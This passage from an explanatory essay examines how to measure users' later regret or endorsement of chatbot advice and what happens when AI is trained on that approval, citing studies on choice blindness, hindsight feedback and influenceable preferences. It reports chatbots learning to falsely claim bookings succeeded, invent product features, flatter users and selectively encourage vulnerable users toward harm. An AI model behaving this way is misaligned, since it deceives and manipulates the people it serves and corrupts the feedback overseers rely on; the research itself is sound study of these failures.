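The comparison is also limited because people choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Timing may also explain part of the difference. Conversations with potential for distortion became more common as the overall share of positive ratings rose, from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. More of these conversations therefore come from months when ratings were higher overall, which could raise their share of positive ratings by up to about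 4 percentage points even if users had no preference for them. Comparing conversations from the same month would remove this problem.

### Asking users directly

A survey can reach people who never went back to complain. In July 2026, the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 UK adults for Uswitch (2026), a British price-comparison service. It asked the 837 who had used AI for advice whether a chatbot had ever given them advice that "turned out to be wrong and caused a real problem". 23% said yes, 64% said no and 13% weren't sure. Of those who said yes, 30% mentioned embarrassment or upset, 25% a financial loss, 24% a health scare and 21% a damaged relationship.

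This result and the figure of 0.018% of conversations could both be right, because the survey counted people over the whole time they had used chatbots. Someone who had 500 conversations, each with a 0.018% chance of ending in voiced regret, would have about a 9% chance of voicing regret at least once. The survey's definition was also broader in some ways, since it included factual mistakes and didn't require people to feel that the AI had overridden their judgement.

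Neither the Uswitch survey nor a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, asked about regret. In the Pearl.com survey, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice, according to PBS News' *take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain of salt* (2026). But a person might lose money on a chatbot's advice and still think it was a reasonable gamble, or regret following advice that was accurate but wrong for her. Both companies also promote their own services, which is a reason to treat their headline figures with some caution.

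Surveys like these also miss people who still believe what the AI told them. Someone who is sure Claude exposed a plot against her will say its advice has never been wrong. Ana would say the same if her fund had done well and nobody had told her about the secret instruction.

Friends and relatives may notice harm that the user can't see. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 reports of harm, and its survey had a separate form for people describing what happened to someone else. The form asked, among other things, whether the person had said that the AI was conscious and how her behaviour or emotions had changed. Such reports can reveal harm that the user would never report herself, but not how common it is, because people with nothing to report have no reason to fill in the form. The reports also replace the user's own judgement with that of a friend or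 relative, who may have his own reasons to dislike what she now believes.

A third approach is to follow a group of users and ask all of them about regret. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third's had no information about the user. The researchers examined, among other things, whether personalisation affected how much people regretted what they had told the chatbot.

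A design like this can show whether regret differs between kinds of chatbot, but not how much regret AI advice itself causes, because everyone received advice from an AI. The researchers also set each day's topic, and five days is a short time to repair a strained relationship or find out that the attempt has made it worse.

People may also need help remembering. In a questionnaire from *Safety Nudges* (2026), users look over a month of their own chats and recall a decision that would have had meaningful consequences if the chatbot had been wrong. This should bring back cases that a general question would miss. But another question asks whether they "received or followed" bad advice, so the answers don't distinguish people who ignored the advice from those who acted on it.

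A researcher could go further by asking users to pick one such decision from their chat history and say what they did and whether they would do it again. If the chatbot had made a factual claim, the researcher could check it, show the user any mistake, and repeat the question. This would give ordinary users something close to a debriefing, months after the conversation, about a decision that mattered to them. Some users who still believed the chatbot might change their minds. Others would reject the correction, and the researcher would have to record both their continued approval and the evidence that they were wrong.

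## How far can a verdict given after a debriefing be trusted?

Suppose Ana has heard about the chatbot's secret instruction and says she is happy with the risky fund. She may be sincere, but several psychological effects could have led her to say this even if the fund suited her badly, and others could have led her to reject a fund that suited her well. Psychologists have studied most of these effects for decades, usually with photographs, test scores or political opinions rather than AI advice. An effect makes a verdict less informative if it pushes people towards the same answer regardless of how well the chatbot served them.

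### Defending a choice one never made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 such rounds, or 13%. Counting every suspicion they voiced later, they detected no more than 26% of the swaps.

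Most of the others explained a choice they had not made. Someone who had picked a blonde woman but was now holding a photo of a dark-haired one might say that she liked dark hair. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Johansson said that interviews had ruled out that people had noticed the swap and been afraid to speak up.

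People make the same mistake with AI. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two chatbot answers, a task companies use to collect training data. Each participant judged 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the rejected answer as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had picked an answer explaining that Lucifer's link to the "morning star" comes from the planet Venus. The page then showed her the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and she praised it as specific and accurate.

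Some of these people may have noticed more than they admitted. Nine who had let every swap pass described the switch in a questionnaire at the end, although the questionnaire may have prompted the suspicion. Participants' preferences were probably also weak, since they agreed with the preferences already recorded for these pairs only 56% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. People would presumably be harder to fool about a choice that mattered more to them, such as a pension fund.

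Using AI models as judges may not avoid these problems. Wu tested fifteen models, calmly telling each one that it had preferred the answer it had just rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Some models seemed to rely on rereading their own explanations. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5% of the false statements when it had explained its choice beforehand and 52% when it had given only the choice. When Wu told the models truthfully what they had chosen but urged them to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time. Newer, stronger models may do better.

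Unreliable preferences can be hard to spot in a large dataset. In another experiment, Wu reversed some of the recorded preferences used to train reward models, which learn to predict the answers people will prefer. Reversing 10% of them lowered a small reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Reversing about 16% halved the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers, but a developer who checked only accuracy would see little sign of this change.

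Choice blindness shows that Ana could give fluent and sincere reasons for keeping her fund even if they had played no part in her choice, so a researcher should not treat a well-argued endorsement as stronger evidence than a bare one. It does not show that she invented her reasons, since she really did choose the fund.

### When the swapped answer sticks

Defending a view can also make people adopt it. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked people at a Swedish university how far they agreed with 12 political proposals. A tablet then showed participants four of their answers to review, with two secretly moved to the opposite side of the scale. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers and accepted the rest as their own. Some only read the answers aloud, while others also explained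 them. Everyone rated the same proposals on paper a few minutes later and again after a week.

In the first experiment, which had 140 participants, 73% of the altered answers that people had accepted were on the wrong side of the scale a few minutes later, and 41% still were after a week. Only 12% of the unaltered answers had changed sides by then. However, people who had been unsure of their opinion were more likely to accept an alteration, and they might have drifted anyway. A fairer comparison also includes the alterations that people corrected. On a 100-point scale, the altered answers moved about 13 points further than the unaltered ones at first, and about 5 points further after a week. In a second experiment with 232 people, the difference fell from about 12 points to 7.

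Explaining an accepted answer added about 10 points to the initial shift, compared with only reading it aloud. This matters for research on chatbots because people often argue in their own words during a conversation. Smith and colleagues also asked participants whether their opinion had changed, and why, shortly before revealing the chatbot's hidden aim. Writing down reasons at that point could have made people more willing to defend the advice. Researchers can avoid this by collecting only ratings before the debriefing and asking for explanations at the very end.

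Strandberg and colleagues debriefed participants after the final questionnaire, so their experiments show how long an unnoticed influence can last but not how much of it remains once people are told about it. The effect also seems to have limits. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) found that people in Sweden detected no more than 22% of altered answers about election issues, and that the alterations changed how people intended to vote. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), a similar study in Argentina, found no change in voting intentions. The Argentine participants were less confident about the altered answers, even when they didn't notice the alteration. Asking Ana how sure she is might therefore reveal a doubt that she wouldn't express if asked only whether she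 stood by her choice.

People may also forget what they wanted before they were influenced. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people who had accepted an altered answer later misremembered their original answer in the direction of the alteration in 68% of cases. They misremembered only 19% of unaltered answers. If a researcher asks Ana whether the risky fund is what she wanted all along, she may say yes because she has forgotten that she wanted the safe one. The researcher can address this by recording her preference before the conversation and showing it to her during the debriefing. She may still prefer the risky fund, but she will then know that she has changed her mind.

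### Liking what one has chosen or cannot return

People often seem to like an option more after choosing it. In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm had women rate household products, choose one of two to take home, and then rate them all again. They rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. For fifty years, psychologists took results like this as evidence that people justify their choices to themselves.

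Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the ratings could change in this way even if nobody's preferences did. Imagine that Ana slightly prefers the risky fund but, because ratings are imprecise, first gives both funds a 5. She chooses the risky fund, then rates it 6 and the safe fund 4. Her new ratings may reflect a preference that her first ratings missed, even though it looks as if choosing the fund raised her opinion of it. To test this, Chen and Risen had some people rate the options twice before choosing. The ratings of the options they would later choose and reject still moved apart, although they had not yet made the choice that was supposed to cause this.

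Their control group lets researchers measure how much of the change is an illusion. Researchers can also deceive people about what they chose, so that the experimenter, rather than the person's own taste, determines which option she believes she picked. Strandberg and colleagues cite several experiments of this kind in which people came to like the falsely attributed option more and became more likely to choose it later, so choosing probably does change preferences somewhat. In one of these experiments, which used faces, the change had disappeared a week later, which is a reason to repeat the question after a delay. However, changes in political attitudes lasted longer in Strandberg's own experiments.

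Being unable to undo a choice can have a similar effect. In *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert let photography students keep one of two prints they had made. Some could exchange their print over the next few days, and others could not. Those who could not ended up liking their print more. Students did not foresee this, and most preferred to be able to change their minds.

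If Ana's savings are locked into the risky fund, some of her satisfaction may come from being unable to switch. The remedy is to offer her the safe fund, on its original terms and at no cost, before asking for her verdict. The book experiment offered only a dollar. Gilbert and Ebert's results suggest that a real chance to exchange would remove some of the satisfaction that comes from being stuck with a choice. But Ana may already have spent years getting used to the risky fund, and an offer made today would not undo that.

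### Beliefs that outlive their source

A debriefing may also fail to remove a false belief that the deception created. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. Some people were told that they had judged 24 of 25 pairs correctly, and others that they had judged only 10 correctly. The experimenter then explained that he had set the scores in advance, regardless of their answers. Even so, people given high scores still rated their ability at the task higher than people given low scores did.

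One explanation is that people had already found other support for the belief. Someone who hears that she is good at reading suicide notes may recall that friends often confide in her. She still remembers this after the experimenter withdraws the score. If Ana's chatbot convinced her that she had always been too timid with money, she may have found examples in her past that still seem true after the researcher discredits the chatbot.

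Ross and colleagues also tested a remedy. They told some participants about the falsehood and also explained how a first impression can survive after its basis has gone. This generally removed people's mistaken beliefs about their own ability. A researcher could similarly tell Ana that people often keep a conclusion after forgetting or rejecting its source, and then ask which of her reasons she would have thought of without the chatbot.

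Simply telling people that an AI was biased seems to do much less. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an AI that suggested how to finish their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and people's attitudes moved towards it. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, most participants completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

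The assistant also influenced people more than the same suggestions did when presented as ordinary text. This fits with what Strandberg and colleagues found about explaining an answer, since people who accept a suggestion put the argument into their own essay. They then regard the text as their own work, and a warning about the software gives them no particular reason to doubt any sentence in it.

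Corrections that rebut specific claims have worked much better. In the first of four experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 1,092 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The researchers then told the people who had heard the case for the theory that the AI had misled them, and in another conversation an AI rebutted the false claims one by one. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started.

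The recovery may not be complete, because people who had only heard the AI argue against the theory ended up about 12 points below their starting point. The other 6 points could be a lingering effect of the first conversation, or they could reflect the narrower scope of the correction, which dealt only with the false claims. About a quarter of the checkable claims the AI made for the conspiracies were plainly false, and many of the rest were accurate but misleading. To correct Ana's chatbot, a researcher would likewise have to supply the bad years it left out.

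The wording of the question also matters. *Just the Facts* (2026), a related study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, points out that the statement people rate often includes their evidence for the belief. Someone might lower her rating because she now rejects that evidence, yet still believe in the conspiracy. After a correction, a researcher should therefore ask about the conclusion and the argument for it separately.

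### Distrusting the chatbot and keeping the opinion

Flattery is harder to correct, because it may contain no false claim. In the warning-label experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people talking to the flattering chatbot saw either no banner or one of three. The first only identified the chatbot as an AI, the second added a warning about flattery, and the third also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being.

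The simplest label had no detectable effect on any measure. The two explicit warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals by almost a fifth of a standard deviation, and their rating of its objectivity by about a tenth. But the warnings did not reliably change people's belief that they had been in the right, or their willingness to apologise or make amends.

A person can therefore accept that a chatbot tends to flatter its users and still hold the opinion it encouraged. A man who has quarrelled with his brother knows much more about the quarrel than the chatbot does, so if he learns that it would have sided with anyone, he may reasonably say that its support was worthless but that he was still right. He may also think that flattery works on other people but not on him. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this belief as one reason the warnings failed. Another possible reason is that the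 chatbot's effect comes from making people feel understood and cared for, which the warnings did not change either.

His continued belief in his own innocence is therefore weak evidence that he reached it by himself. It would help to compare him with people who had talked to a neutral chatbot. Suppose that, once everyone knows how their chatbot worked, 60% of the flattered group and 45% of the other group think they were in the right. The 15-point difference would be an estimate of how much influence survived the disclosure. Ibrahim and colleagues could not calculate this because all their participants talked to the flattering chatbot.

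The contrast between trust and opinion is also less certain than the study's title suggests. The explicit warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09 of a standard deviation, only slightly less than the significant fall of 0.11 in perceived objectivity. The experiment was not precise enough to rule out either no effect on that belief or a fall of up to 0.2, which would be as large as the fall in trust.

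### Pushes towards regret

Anger at a deception can also make people reject something that was good for them, such as a fund they would have chosen anyway. Or Ana may keep the fund but call it a mistake, because admitting she likes it would feel like excusing the company.

In an experiment on choice, *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action, and that rejecting it changed their later preferences. The experiment involved movements and faces, so it is only a loose parallel to being deceived by a chatbot, but it shows that a rejection, like an endorsement, can be confident and mistaken and still affect what a person wants afterwards.

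People's reactions to the same disclosure vary a lot. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults chat for a month with Day, a companion chatbot that had a goal for each conversation. When the researchers revealed the goals, all 22 changed how they saw their conversations. One concluded that Day had been the "mastermind". Another said that it didn't matter at all, because nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use it. Sixteen still gave Day credit for responding to them, and described those moments as meaningful. The study is too small to show how common each reaction is, but it suggests that some verdicts depend more on a person's attitude to being managed by a machine than on what the machine did.

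Giving the same correction to people who have not been misled can help separate anger from a considered change of mind. Costello and colleagues did something close to this in their fourth experiment, where people whose AI had argued against a conspiracy theory also received a correction of the AI's false claims. Their belief in the theory stayed low, so they evidently did not reject the conclusion just because the AI had used some bad arguments for it. This is reassuring, but people probably resent an AI that exaggerates in support of a true conclusion less than one that secretly works for a fund company.

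In a steering experiment, the unsteered group has no secret goal to hear about, but the researcher could tell everyone that some of the chatbots had one, ask for a verdict, then reveal who had talked to which chatbot and ask again. Both groups would give their first verdict under the same suspicion. If steered savers rejected their fund much more often after learning that their own chatbot was dishonest, the increase would show the effect of that disclosure. It would not show whether their anger was misplaced, since it is reasonable to be angry about being deceived.

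Luck also causes mistaken regret. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to judge the quality of medical decisions and gambles described to them. People judged the same decision more favourably when it turned out well, even though they knew everything the decision-maker had known. If the risky fund falls by a third, Ana may decide she was foolish to choose it and the chatbot was wicked to recommend it, even though an honest adviser might have recommended it too.

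The simplest remedy is to ask before anyone knows the result. If that isn't possible, the researcher can compare steered and unsteered savers whose funds had the same returns, so that luck affects both groups alike. He can also ask Ana whether the choice was reasonable given what she could have known at the time, though Baron and Hershey asked their participants much the same question and the outcome still affected their answers.

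Finally, people may give the answer that the researcher seems to want, which a debriefing about manipulation makes fairly obvious. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that such effects are not a serious problem in online experiments, but that evidence concerns people who have to guess the researcher's hypothesis. Two participants in the study of Day said they had adjusted what they told the chatbot because they knew the research was about values. Fear of looking gullible can also have the opposite effect, leading someone to insist that she was never fooled.

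Real stakes reduce the temptation to please, since Ana is unlikely to give up a fund she likes just to be agreeable. Making the question less conspicuous also helps. Strandberg and colleagues mixed the altered proposals with new ones in the later questionnaires. A researcher could similarly ask Ana about her fund a week later, among questions about other investments, without mentioning the experiment.

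### Where the remedies conflict

Waiting a week or a month gives anger time to cool and lets some of the extra liking for a chosen option fade. But it also means that luck in how the choice turns out can affect the verdict again, and it gives Ana time to read the news, talk to friends and get used to what she owns. Some participants will not come back. Asking both immediately and later is better than asking only once, but if the answers differ, the researcher has to decide whether Ana has calmed down or merely adapted.

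Corrections have a similar problem, because a thorough correction is another attempt to persuade. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, an AI model delivered the correction, and AI models had also lowered belief in conspiracy theories among people whom nobody had misled. The researchers could defend the correction because about 91% of the theories were false. A fact-check can't establish that Ana should prefer the safe fund. Explaining to her how beliefs outlast their source may also go too far and make her disown opinions she would have formed without the chatbot.

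Comparing Ana with people who learned about the steering earlier has a weakness too. The notices that Smith and colleagues displayed made people less inclined to act on the advice, even once everyone knew the hidden aim. But people who know that a chatbot is trying to manipulate them have a different conversation with it, in which they may argue more and may dismiss good advice along with the bad. Their verdict shows what difference the timing made, but it isn't a neutral standard for correcting everyone else's.

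Knowing which way each effect pushes can still help a researcher interpret a result. If people have just heard an angry account of the company's conduct and can return to the safe fund for free, a decision to keep the risky one deserves more weight than usual, because those conditions favour regret. Regret deserves more weight when people have had to defend the risky fund in writing and can't leave it, because those conditions favour endorsement. But most debriefings push in both directions, and the size of each effect depends on the person, the topic and the wording, so a researcher can't calculate the net effect and subtract it from Ana's answer.

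## What happens when an AI is trained to earn later approval?

The biases in Ana's verdict become more serious if a company uses verdicts like hers to train its chatbot. A researcher can allow for a bias when interpreting her answer, but training rewards the chatbot for whatever wins approval, so anything that makes people approve of bad advice raises its score.

### How ratings become a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used training method, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score that fits these choices. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is:

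1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

People usually make these comparisons before they know how the advice will turn out, like Priya when she called the chatbot's draft perfect. The chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by giving better advice or by making people too optimistic.

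In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to advise simulated shoppers and rewarded it for the shoppers' satisfaction at the end of the conversation. Satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the shoppers ended up worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The model had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. *RLHS* describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone makes it a target.

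### Rating advice after its consequences

The correction that Liang and colleagues propose is hindsight feedback, a rating of an AI's help that people give after its consequences are known. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and real people would have to suffer the bad ones, so the researchers simulate them:

1. A simulated customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shop's chatbot can see the price and eight features of each of three televisions, but the customer has to ask.
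2. After the conversation, the customer buys one of the televisions or leaves without one.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" works out what happens next, for example that the new television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
4. The customer does the same at a second shop with different chatbot answers, then decides which shop gave better service.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on thousands of these comparisons in the usual way.

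Ordinary training on immediate ratings leaves out the third step. That step removes the reward for exaggeration because the chatbot's praise can persuade the customer to buy a television but can't improve the simulated television. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. Liang and colleagues mostly used a large model, Llama-3.1-70B, to play the customer and simulate the outcomes. When the much smaller model behind the chatbot simulated the outcomes instead, shoppers still benefited, though slightly less.

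A shopper's actual benefit was scored as 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if her purchase lacked the feature she needed. If it had the feature, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. A shopper who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score about 0.77.

The researchers then tested two chatbots on 200 people in the United States. Half shopped with a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half with one trained on hindsight ratings. Everyone rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product had the required feature, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers calculated the regret rate from those choices.

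| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The last three rows show that one chatbot was much worse than the other, and that people recognised this as soon as they had the facts. A developer who saw only the first row would have concluded that the two were equally good.

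However, the facts in this experiment were unusually simple. The researchers told each participant which feature she needed, so the chatbot could not change what she wanted, and a product either had the feature or didn't. Regret mostly meant discovering that a belief was false, as when Norma opens the yellow box and finds pears. The shopping was also imaginary, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance.

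Even with such simple facts, hindsight feedback could miss a false statement. In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. One suitable model cost $950 and another $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings told her that only the $950 model was suitable, and she bought it. She then learned that it did have adjustable racks, but nobody told her about the cheaper one, so she knew of no reason to complain.

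Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight, since the customer learns only about the product she bought. They also tried "oracle" hindsight, which reveals everything about all the products, and found that it made satisfaction match actual benefit more closely. A company could do this for dishwashers, but it would be much harder for pensions or marriages, where nobody knows how the rejected option would have turned out.

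### When the chatbot changes the judge

Hindsight feedback comes from a person's later self, who is better informed but whom the AI has had more time to change. The equations behind RLHS represent a person's preferences as a constant, θ. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let θ change over time and let the AI influence it.

They divide a person's dealings with an AI into H steps, numbered from 0 to H − 1. At step t, the world is in state sₜ, the AI takes action aₜ, and the person's state of mind is θₜ, which covers everything that affects her evaluations, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ) is the value that someone in state of mind θ puts on what happens at that step. To score the whole sequence, a developer adds up the steps, but first has to decide whose values to use:

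- **Initial preferences:** Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀)
- **Current preferences:** Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)
- **Final preferences:** Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H)

Under the first rule, the person as she was at the start judges every step. Under the second, she judges each step as she experiences it. Under the third, the person she has become looks back and judges every step.

The three rules can recommend three different actions even when there are only two steps. Suppose the first step is Ana's conversation with a chatbot and the second is her first year with the fund she chooses. The chatbot can explain the funds evenly, after which she picks the safe one and keeps her old attitude to risk. It can encourage her to be bolder, after which she picks a mixed fund and comes to like it. Or it can pressure her for hours, which she hates at the time, until she picks the risky fund and becomes an enthusiast who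 is grateful for the pressure. Her attitude changes during the conversation and then stays the same, so θ₁ and θ₂ are equal. These are the invented values she puts on each step:

| Chatbot's approach | Conversation, judged by Ana before | Year with the fund, judged by Ana before | Conversation, judged by Ana afterwards | Year with the fund, judged by Ana afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
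| Encourage | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Pressure | 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

Adding the relevant values gives each approach a total under each rule:

| Chatbot's approach | Initial preferences | Current preferences | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | 5 + 5 = **10** | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Encourage | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 8 = **12** | 5 + 8 = 13 |
| Pressure | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 9 = 9 | 9 + 9 = **18** |

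A chatbot that maximised her initial preferences would explain, one that maximised her current preferences would encourage her, and one that maximised her final preferences would pressure her. Maximising her current preferences rules out pressure only because it takes into account how much she disliked it at the time. Maximising her final preferences leaves out that dislike, because by the end she no longer minds the pressure.

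Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF close to the final-preferences rule, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. They call that rule a "carte blanche" for influence. The current-preferences rule is only somewhat safer. In one of their examples, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He values the first exposure at −100, but once converted he values each further exposure at +100. Over three or more steps, the current-preferences rule favours converting him. They also prove a more general result about permanent changes to a person. If she would be more satisfied per step after the change than she could ever be without it, the rule favours changing her, provided the AI plans far enough ahead.

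The initial-preferences rule also has faults. A therapy chatbot that served a man's first-day preferences would keep encouraging his unhealthy habits of thought, even if he would later have come to question them. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate a poet's life. An AI following his initial preferences would push him into that life and keep him there.

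Waiting longer before asking for the rating can help or hurt. Carroll and colleagues find that planning further ahead exposes harms that take time to appear, such as users losing trust in a service that feeds them clickbait. But it also allows forms of influence that are too slow for a short conversation, and gives them more time to take effect. Asking Ana after a year would catch a chatbot that had lied about fees, but it would also reward one that had spent the year changing her tastes.

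They compare eight rules and find that each either rewards questionable influence or is too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious rule allows the AI to influence someone only if her current self, and every version of her that could result, would judge its behaviour at least as good as doing nothing. If doing nothing would have the same result as the even-handed explanation, the rule would forbid both encouraging and pressuring Ana, because her earlier self objects to both. It would also forbid a lot of good teaching, whenever the pupil would rather stay as he is.

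### Manipulation learned from user feedback

Carroll and colleagues reasoned from invented examples. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training on users' approval produces manipulation. They repeatedly trained a small, safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

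In one setting, the model tried to book travel for users, but its booking tool always failed, and the users couldn't see the error. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In another, users described temptations such as drug use and rewarded the model for supporting the behavior, so it learned to encourage it.

A third setting comes closest to rewarding later approval. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and then decided. The researchers set up the experiment so that those who went ahead enjoyed it, which could raise their ratings of the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the dangers and made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic, since harmful choices don't always start out pleasant. But when they do, a rating given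 after the choice and before the damage rewards the AI for leading the user to make that choice.

The researchers also tested what happens when only a few users reward bad behaviour. In the setting about temptations, they made 2% of users easily influenced and had the rest reward sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their descriptions and encouraged only them to give in, while still advising everyone else responsibly. A company that looked at average satisfaction or average regret could easily miss this. A survey of 1,000 users would include about 20 of these users, and if half of them regretted what they had done, the overall regret rate would rise by one percentage point.

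The researchers designed the simulated users in these experiments to reward bad behaviour, so the results show that training can find and exploit such people, but not how many of them exist. Two months later, Liang and colleagues added some evidence from real people. They trained chatbots on ratings from an AI, then had human shoppers use them. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings misled shoppers often enough to leave them worse off. Both sets of experiments used models that are small by current standards. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, because the cause is imperfect feedback and not a weakness of the particular method.

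### What people would endorse on reflection

To avoid rewarding approval that the AI itself has produced, a developer can ask what the person would endorse if she thought about it properly. OpenAI takes roughly this approach in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the version of 29 October 2026, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

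A passage from OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns against two mistakes. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" will fail people in situations they didn't foresee. But a model that privately decides what someone really wants replaces their judgement with its own, which OpenAI says risks "paternalism or worse". OpenAI therefore wants its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. Its example is a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model may point this out and help him reflect, but it must not act as though he had already made the decision it predicts.

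Under this rule, Ana's chatbot should have told her about the fund's bad years, asked whether she still wanted it, and relied on her answer instead of the prediction. But the model still has to predict which considerations would matter to her, and its choice of what to mention can steer her too. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email seems open to the same complaint, since hardly anyone would object to a reminder to sleep on it. The right response is less clear for a cautious saver who might decide, after much reflection, that she had been too cautious all her life.

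Hypothetical endorsement has advantages over asking people afterwards. A model can apply it before influencing anyone, and to choices that nobody can undo. It also doesn't reward the model for changing people, as long as the imagined person is the user as she was before the conversation. But nobody can observe what that imagined person would say. If Ana tells a researcher that she regrets the fund, the company has to deal with what she said. With hypothetical endorsement, the AI has to guess the opinions of the imaginary judge that Sugden found in *Nudge*, and nothing Ana says can refute its guess.

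Earlier decisions by people and other systems influence how the model makes this guess. The developer decides what counts as reflection, and people or other AI models decide which answers to reward in training. For example, Anthropic wrote a constitution for Claude, which *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes as playing a crucial role in training. Anthropic nevertheless warns that Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI also acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", in a passage quoted by KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). A written rule about reflection is therefore evidence of what a company is aiming for, but users' own answers are needed to show whether it has succeeded.

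Hypothetical and measured endorsement can be hard to tell apart. The hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues used for training were hypothetical: a language model gave them on behalf of imaginary customers. Only the 200 people in the final study gave measured ones. The researchers also compared the model with real people in ten shopping scenarios, with 30 people judging each, and the model preferred the same shop as the majority every time. That is encouraging for questions about dishwashers, where most people want the same thing from a shop assistant. But it is weak evidence that a model can predict what one particular person would think of her pension or her divorce.

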